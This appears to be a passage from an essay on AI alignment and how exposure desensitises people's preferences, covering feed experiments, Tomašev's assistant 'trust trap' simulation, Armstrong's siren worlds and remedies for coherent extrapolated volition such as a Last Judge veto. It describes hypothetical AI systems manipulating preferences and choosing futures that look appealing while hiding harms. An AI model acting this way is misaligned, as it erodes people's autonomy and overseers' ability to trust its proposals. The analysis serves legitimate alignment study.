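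Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection works. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, also in 2025, reported a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of the social network X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures, then moved them up or down in people's feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and people who saw more felt colder, in each case by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

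*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an older experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's feeds. The users' own posts became more positive or negative to match, although nobody had tried to persuade them of anything. The effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The paper also cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

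These experiments still don't isolate repeated exposure. A hostile post may contain an argument or a new fact, so someone who sees more hostile posts also gets different information. The effect of co-writing is even harder to classify. In a 2023 experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and their views shifted. They may have found its suggestions convincing, or got used to seeing that opinion in their own writing.

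To separate the two, researchers could adapt the experiment on F by having an AI mention the subject to half of the participants every day without adding anything new. A 2-point change in how warmly people feel towards their opponents is very different from a considered change in what they want for humanity. But these experiments lasted days or weeks, and many people may use the same assistant for years.

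### Limits on influence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan, Carroll and colleagues, argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change too much with time and context to guide a general-purpose assistant. They think an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

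This helps with the choir and the propaganda. A good music teacher may lead a pupil to love something she used to hate, but a good news service shouldn't get its audience used to cruelty. Roles give less guidance about F, because nobody has yet had the job of introducing humanity to possible futures, and a teacher, a travel guide and an advocate would each do it differently. The people who negotiate the standards may also have got used to some of those futures already.

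Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people's preferences and propose rules for how. Under these rules, an AI should keep a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values from working against one another. It should follow a course she would endorse in hindsight, limit how much and how quickly it changes her, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran state the rules mathematically but don't test them on people or in a simulation.

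Several of these rules might not prevent gradual desensitisation. If the woman has got used to F by the time the AI asks whether she endorses what happened, she will probably say yes. The rule about factual beliefs helps more than it might seem to, since Pillai and colleagues found that repetition made false headlines more believable. But an AI could satisfy that rule and still desensitise her by showing her only true statements about F.

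The limit on change is the most direct protection. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy with those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or lessons from a human tutor. They cap the difference at any moment and also cap its sum over time:

total influence = the sum, over all time steps, of the distance between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under the baseline

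The sum would stop an AI from moving someone a long way in many small steps. But it also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the choir changed the woman's preferences by 1 unit for 300 days, the total would be 300. An upheaval of 10 units that lasted 10 days would total 100. A harmless new hobby would therefore use three times as much of the allowance as a brief but drastic change. The limit on the difference at any moment could rule out the upheaval, but it wouldn't reduce the hobby's total.

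### An assistant that holds people back

AI could also cause trouble by keeping people's values as they are. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people who each had a personal AI assistant. They represented each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions for values that matter throughout society and 20 for values specific to a community. A second point represented the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, and it drifted over time or sometimes jumped.

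At each of 10,000 steps, a person's values moved slightly at random and were also pulled towards her neighbours' values, the values that currently worked best, and her assistant's picture of her. The assistant kept updating that picture from her past values, so the picture was always somewhat out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of the assistant's pull "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that the term is unusual and that the pull could also be seen as a kind of influence.

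The stronger the pull, the worse people kept up with their surroundings and the longer they took to recover from a sudden change. Recovery was especially slow when the assistant pulled strongly and learned slowly. In one test with an extreme change, people whose assistants pulled weakly soon recovered, while those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted. They kept using their assistants anyway, because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

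For one person, leaving out her neighbours and assuming steady drift, they derive how far behind she ends up:

lag = speed of drift × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and w is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. At the standard values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she would be 20 steps behind if the assistant had no pull, 40 steps behind at the standard pull of 0.1, and 120 steps behind at a pull of 0.5. An assistant that learns faster does less harm, and with a pull of 0.1 and a λ of 0.5, she would be 24 steps behind.

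These results depend on the assumption that people do better by adopting whatever values suit current conditions, which makes the lag a loss by definition. But if a society is getting used to torture, someone who lags 120 steps behind is better off morally than someone who keeps up. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish good changes from harmful ones, and that strong attachment to old values might protect people in some catastrophes.

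Their suggested remedy has the same weakness. The assistant would weaken its pull whenever a person's values were far from the ones that suited her surroundings, and strengthen it again once she had caught up. It would therefore stop holding her back when society was changing fastest, whether for better or worse. In the case of the woman and F, the assistant would first have to know whether she ought to accept F.

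### Futures chosen for how they look

An AI that never tried to change anyone could still mislead people through the futures it offered them. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligence confined to proposing future worlds. It has to describe honestly how to create each one, and people decide whether to go ahead. It can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose, so it would look for a *siren world*, one that people find irresistible but that hides something terrible.

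The version that Armstrong thinks might tempt him looks complicated, wrong and scary at first, with a hint of something deeper. As he explored it, he would feel that he was beginning to understand the world and the nature of goodness. Yudkowsky reported something similar about the world he invented to offend himself. Although no evil AI was trying to deceive Yudkowsky, the comparison shows why a feeling of growing insight is weak evidence that a future is good.

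Armstrong argues that an AI can find a siren world without being evil, if it searches thoroughly enough for the world that people would rate most highly. Such a search selects for whatever raises the rating. If people rated each future after a month of getting used to it, the search would favour futures that are easy to get used to, as well as futures that are good.

This becomes dangerous when futures differ much more in how much they would grow on the woman than in how good they are for her. Suppose her eventual rating of a future is the sum of these two quantities, which follow independent bell curves with standard deviations of 3 points and 1 point. If an AI searches 1,000 futures and picks the one with the highest rating, that rating will be about 10.2 points above average, but only about 1.0 of those points will come from the future being good for her. If it searches a million, the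 rating will be about 15.4 points above average, with about 1.5 of those points coming from goodness.

So the longer search still finds a slightly better future, but its rating becomes much more misleading. The result is worse if the futures that grow on people tend to be bad ones. In this example, once the correlation between the two qualities falls below −1/3, searching more futures makes the chosen future worse on average. Nobody knows what the correlation is for real futures, and it could easily be positive if people get used to good futures more readily than to bad ones.

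Armstrong recommends searching less thoroughly, for example by accepting a future that is good enough rather than seeking the highest-rated one. Perhaps very few of the futures that pass a reasonable test are elaborate traps, so an AI that stops early is less likely to find one. How well this works depends on the test. An AI that asked only whether the woman could come to accept a future might stop at the dreary one.

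## How could extrapolation be designed to withstand desensitisation?

A designer worried that exposure will wear down people's objections could give somebody a veto, vary what the AI shows people, make them wait before deciding, or ask them in advance how much a later change of mind should count. None of these remedies removes the effect of exposure, but they fail in different ways, so combining several might work better than using one alone.

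In the model of futures A and B, the woman loses a fifth of her remaining shock each time she imagines a future. Her ratings end up close to +4 for A, +5 for B and +0.5 for a dreary third future, and she accepts any future she rates above zero.

### A judge with a veto

In his CEV paper, Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person chosen by the programmers. Before the AI did anything irrevocable, the judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky feared that people who saw the outcome might meddle, and a yes-or-no answer gives the judge little room to do so. For example, if religious terrorists were building the AI, he wouldn't want them to look ahead, discover that everyone becomes an atheist, and change the design.

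His main doubt was whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. As in his later essay on eutopia, he expected even a good future to horrify us. But he was unwilling to let an AI proceed unchecked, because his general rule was to trust nothing until he had seen it work better than he did. He left open whether a safe design would need a judge.

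In the model, the judge's preparation sets the threshold for approval. A judge who has imagined a future n times approves it only if *b*, the rating that future would eventually reach, is above 10 × 0.8^n.

| Times the judge has imagined each future | b must be above | A (b = 4) | B (b = 5) | Dreary future (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No | No | No |
| 4 | 4.1 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | 3.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
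| 14 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An unprepared judge rejects every future, including B, while a very well-prepared one accepts even the dreary one. After four exposures, a judge would accept only B, but the programmers would have to know already how good the futures were to know to stop at four.

Designers are also likely to remove a judge who keeps saying no. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes sensible designers who switch off the veto after it has blocked several launches, because they suspect a fault and fear that a rival will launch something worse. A judge who was shocked by every good future would also block one launch after another.

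The essay is mainly about giving the veto to an extrapolated person instead of a living one. The extrapolation could go wrong, even though a judge who understands everything about the outcome might seem to solve the problem of preparation. Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve, but have a slightly mistaken idea of what a human mind is. They end up with a very intelligent being that is not quite Steve. It sees their mistake, feels that something non-human shouldn't overrule a human project, and approves the launch. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't understand what went wrong, and the AI is doing what its designers specified. The essay doesn't argue against having a judge, but compares it to a seat belt, which becomes dangerous if the driver thinks it protects against everything.

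### What should the earlier self want?

An AI could ask the extrapolated self what the earlier, more ignorant self should want, rather than what it wants now. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, argues that learning more destroys the desires an AI is supposed to satisfy, just as nobody would watch a film they already knew. A commenter replied that CEV already consults the wiser self about what the earlier self should want. The commenter might well recommend a film to a friend without wanting to watch it again.

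This is Railton's ideal adviser again, and it handles boredom well. If the woman imagined a delightful future until it bored her, she could still tell her earlier self, "You would love this."

It also helps a little with shock. In the model, an adviser who has got used to B remembers that it starts badly. The first four evenings there would be unpleasant, and the ratings wouldn't total more than zero until the ninth, so she would advise against a week's visit but recommend a long stay. An AI that only asked her how she felt about B now would miss how unpleasant the start would be for her earlier self.

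But her advice depends on the +5 at the end. If that number reflects only what she has got used to, she is passing on her changed preference as advice. Her earlier self may also have objected to B for reasons unrelated to unpleasant evenings.

The post's author raised a related worry in the comments. Once a machine could answer any question, working out how intelligence works would lose much of its point, and praising someone for doing it would be absurd. The commenter's question therefore allows an adviser who knows everything to tell the woman that discovery is overrated. It allows the adviser just as well to tell her to avoid having things spoiled, as people in F do when they keep science out of conversation.

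### Agreement across many orders

To deal with path dependence, an AI could predict what the woman would want after considering the possible futures in many different orders, and act only where the results agree. Ten futures have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the AI would have to work from a sample.

In the version of the model where accepting one future makes her rate the others 2 points lower, she prefers whichever she imagined first. CEV would hold back because the two orders disagree. But after five exposures to each future, her ratings averaged over both orders are −0.3 for A and +0.7 for B. B's one-point lead is the same as the gap between their eventual ratings when neither future affects the other. Averaging cancels the effect of order because it helped each future in one prediction and hurt it in the other.

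Averaging can't cancel the push towards acceptance that all the predictions share, so the AI would have to vary the amount of exposure as well as the order, and include predictions with no exposure. Hardly any future would then be accepted in every prediction, because she accepts a future on first sight only if its b is above 10.

Desensitisation is less likely to change how a person ranks imagined futures than whether she accepts them. In the basic model, she prefers B to A after any equal number of exposures to each, including none. An AI could therefore be fairly confident that B suits her better than A while admitting that it doesn't know whether she wants either of them in place of our world. Even the ranking becomes unreliable if some shocks fade faster than others, because she can then prefer A at first and B after more exposures.

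### Approval from both selves

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, define a person's will by her final judgements after deliberation, so the later self's judgements prevail. They follow Thomas Hobbes, who called the will "the last appetite, or aversion" before an action. But whoever decides when to act then decides which judgement comes last. If an AI acted after the woman had imagined B three times, her will would be against B, but if it acted after the fourth time, her will would be in favour.

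The AI could instead require approval from both the earlier and the later self. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagines humans designing a paradise for dogs and removing the dogs' urge to dominate one another. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Another commenter warned against confusing this lack of complaint with willingly choosing the change. Dogs as they are now would rather dominate. Requiring the earlier self's approval is meant to block changes that only the later self would accept.

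This rule blocks too many futures. In the model, the earlier self rejects A, B and the dreary future, so the AI does nothing. A similar rule in Carroll and colleagues' analysis of changing preferences kept the woman out of a choir that she would have loved.

The rule becomes less restrictive if the two selves approve different things. The earlier self could approve a procedure, such as spending five evenings on each future with equally full information about both, and the later self could approve the result. In the basic model, this would lead to B. This version of the rule also lets the woman refuse to take part, which she may want to do if she fears being won over.

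A designer might go further and require the later self to approve of the procedure too. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* shows how that could backfire. It imagines a mind called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure only if it produces Dave. The requirement favours minds like his. Suppose every reasonable extrapolation of Steve, the person being extrapolated, would object to a procedure that favours minds like Dave. Those extrapolations would all fail the test, because they disapprove of the procedure that produced them. Dave would pass and become Steve's representative, even though the extrapolations that failed would have represented Steve better.

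Something similar could happen to the woman who spends a month imagining F. An AI might keep only the predictions in which she was glad of that month. It would do better to also keep the predictions in which she resented it, and count those as evidence against the procedure.

### A delay before judgement

The experiments on extinction suggest that an old aversion may return after a rest. An AI could therefore wait before asking the woman for her verdict, or predict what she would say after a wait.

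Suppose she imagines A and B five times each, which brings them to +0.7 and +1.7, and then doesn't think about either for three months. If half the aversion she lost returns, A and B fall to about −2.6 and −1.6, and she rejects both again. Imagining them more often beforehand wouldn't change the verdict. With half of the lost aversion returning, her rested rating is:

rested rating = b − 5 − 5 × 0.8^n

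A stays below −1 and B stays below zero however large n becomes. The delay has raised the pass mark to at least 5. Real aversions might not behave like this, since habituation tends to go faster or further after several rounds of repetition and rest. If a woman came back to B every few months, less of the shock might return each time.

It isn't obvious why the rested judgement should count for more. It is a better guide to whether people would choose B from where they are now, but the woman's judgement while she is still used to B may be a better guide to how people would feel after moving there, since they would live with B every day. This differs from buying something from a door-to-door salesman, which many countries let people cancel within a week or two. That rule makes sense because the buyer will have to use the product after the salesman has gone.

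She spends the three-month break in our world, so she gets another three months of exposure to it. The delay is therefore neutral when she compares A with B, but not when she compares either of them with the present.

A delay is most useful for separating her feelings from her reasons. If she shudders at B again after three months but still thinks it would be better, and can explain why, her acceptance probably didn't depend on being desensitised. If she shudders and can no longer see what convinced her, the AI should trust her acceptance less. It would be fair to give her back her notes before asking her, because people forget good arguments too.

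### Asking how much the change should count

A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. The woman might want to lose her disgust at unfamiliar customs, or she might want to keep it as a warning. An AI could ask her which she prefers before the exposure begins.

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed combining a person's many partial and conflicting preferences into one consistent scale for comparing outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) discusses the agenda. An AI would work from her preferences at a single time, or over a short period, and fill the gaps by predicting her answers to brief hypothetical questions. The questions have to be brief because a long description could sway her or give her a new preference. The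 AI would then weight her preferences and add them up. Her meta-preferences would have a formal role in this step, raising or lowering the weights of her other preferences. A meta-preference such as a vague wish to be more consistent need not outweigh her love for a particular person.

In the model, suppose she wants her initial shock to count for a fraction w of its full size. A then scores 4 − 10w and B scores 5 − 10w. Both pass if w is 0, neither passes if w is 1, and only B passes if w is between 0.4 and 0.5. Her meta-preference about w therefore determines which of them pass, and she has probably never thought about it. She might give one answer if the AI called her reaction "disgust at unfamiliar customs" and another if it called it "your conscience".

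Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations, where people's usual concepts may not work. This keeps the AI from relying on a snap reaction to F, but leaves it with little information to work from. His method's treatment of bad forecasts is more helpful. People often imagine that success will satisfy them for good, and he would have the AI correct this as a factual error. By the same reasoning, the AI could correct the woman's belief that F would horrify her for the rest of her life, while keeping any objection that doesn't depend on that belief.

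Because the method starts from one moment, later exposure can't corrupt the result, but later moral progress can't improve it much either. Armstrong also found it hard to allow for people changing in ways that nobody had specified in advance. He expected people to reject what a machine told them they really preferred, and suggested involving them in working out the answer. He also raised the possibility that, if the result seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. That would bring back the influence his short questions were meant to keep out.

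### Who controls the change?

Nora Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about, rather than by whether the new values are better. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Several of the remedies above could prevent legitimate changes, because they protect people by keeping them as they are.

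Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and could stop whenever he liked. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches videos about jazz because a recommendation system keeps offering them. Ammann thinks that the change is legitimate for Daniel and illegitimate for Elsa, with Finley somewhere in between. She provisionally puts the most weight on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

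The ratings in the model contain none of this information. Two women could each reach +0.7 after imagining A five times, one out of curiosity and the other because her assistant brought up A every evening. To apply Ammann's criterion, an AI would have to record who chose each exposure and whether the woman could have refused it.

The freedom to stop also protects the woman less as the process goes on. For the first four exposures to A, she rates it below zero and might want to quit. From the fifth onwards she likes it, so she has little reason to. She could protect herself by scheduling breaks in advance, or by asking a friend who isn't taking part to stop the process if she seems to be changing in a way she had said she didn't want.

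Daniel also started with a suspicion that jazz was worth the effort. Yudkowsky had a similar suspicion when he built his invented world out of ideas he thought arguably good. The woman who is repelled by F may have no such suspicion. And if an AI only predicts her reflection, she isn't directing it. The AI would have to predict when she would take a break, change the subject or refuse to continue, and follow those choices in its prediction. Some predictions would then end early, with F still looking horrible to her.

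### Keeping choices reversible

If no test of a changed preference is reliable, people could avoid taking irreversible actions based on that preference. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time working out what kind of future it wants. He called this period the Long Reflection. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* groups the Long Reflection with CEV as an earlier attempt to decide how to direct a superintelligence.

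Yudkowsky used a similar idea to decide whose wishes an AI should start with. He rejected the suggestion that it should grant each individual's extrapolated wishes, although he thought people might eventually choose that arrangement. An AI that began with humanity's collective wishes could later hand control to individuals. If it began with individuals, nobody could later redesign the rules for how their wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

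This protects well against mistakes that people still recognise as mistakes, but less well against desensitisation, which can remove the wish to go back. Suppose the woman tries living in the dreary future, and rates worlds on a scale where our own starts at zero. After 14 exposures she just about accepts the dreary future. If she now judges other worlds by its standards and takes 2 points off each, she rates our world at −2. She is free to leave but doesn't want to, although on her first evening she would have left immediately.

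A society could partly guard against desensitisation by making sure some people always stay outside B. They could visit those who had moved there, hear their reasons, and point out what had become harder to notice from inside. The outsiders would have grown used to their own world too, so their horror wouldn't settle whether B was bad. But they would preserve a point of view that might otherwise disappear without anyone having argued against it.

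Waiting also has drawbacks. People would go on dying during a long reflection, perhaps of things that an AI could cure. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson objected that ordinary choices add up, within decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse, so preventing them would require a powerful world government. People would then get used to living under that government over the course of the reflection.

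### Doesn't choosing a fair process already require values?

Somebody has to decide how well to prepare a judge, how long a rest should last and how much a first shock should count. In the model, those decisions determine whether the woman stays where she is, moves to B, or settles for something dreary. To make them fairly, people need some idea of what matters, and exposure may already have shaped that idea. An idealised version of the woman can't make these decisions, because somebody would first have to choose how to idealise her.

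Yudkowsky accepted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". A commenter on *A theory of human values* likewise thought that, however many layers of caution people add, they must at some point hand control to a procedure for reflection they specified in advance.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the first procedure only has to work well enough to find a better one, and programmers could spend years testing and improving it before relying on it. People improve their own thinking in the same way. Someone who is exhausted and hungry can tell, without a theory of ideal reflection, that she should sleep and eat before making a big decision. The answer is convincing for the crudest problems, such as giving A seven evenings and B only five, but less convincing for desensitisation, which can get harder to notice with every new version of the procedure.

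Yudkowsky also answers by supposing that the terrorists are careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and that they ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an. They need advice that could rescue someone from errors he can't see, and that he would want them to follow too. Yudkowsky says he asks himself what advice he would give the terrorists, and then follows it. He thinks this reasoning would lead both sides to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity instead of only their own.

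The same test can settle much about exposure. A woman who loves F and a man who hates it could agree to spend equal time on F and its rivals, to hold each to the same standard of accuracy, and to use no rewards or threats. Each would want these rules if the other were in charge. The rules would still depend on values, but the two share those values and wouldn't have to agree about F first. The test rules out a procedure designed to make F win.

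Asking whether someone could recommend a policy to everyone doesn't settle how quickly a future must appeal to people to be acceptable. An adventurous person may want to try any future that people could come to love, while a cautious one may want to stay in the present unless a future appeals to her almost at once. Each could sincerely recommend that policy to everyone, including the other. Refusing to choose between the policies doesn't help, because doing nothing keeps people in the present, as the cautious person wants.

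The philosopher William MacAskill described a similar problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). To stop anyone from locking in their values too early, a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free debate. He called this the lock-in paradox but still thought the attempt worth making. Some commitments leave more room for later correction than others, and people with very different hopes for the future can often tell which ones do. They could also argue about the pass mark before an AI had shown them any particular future, when none of them would know which future a high or low mark would favour.
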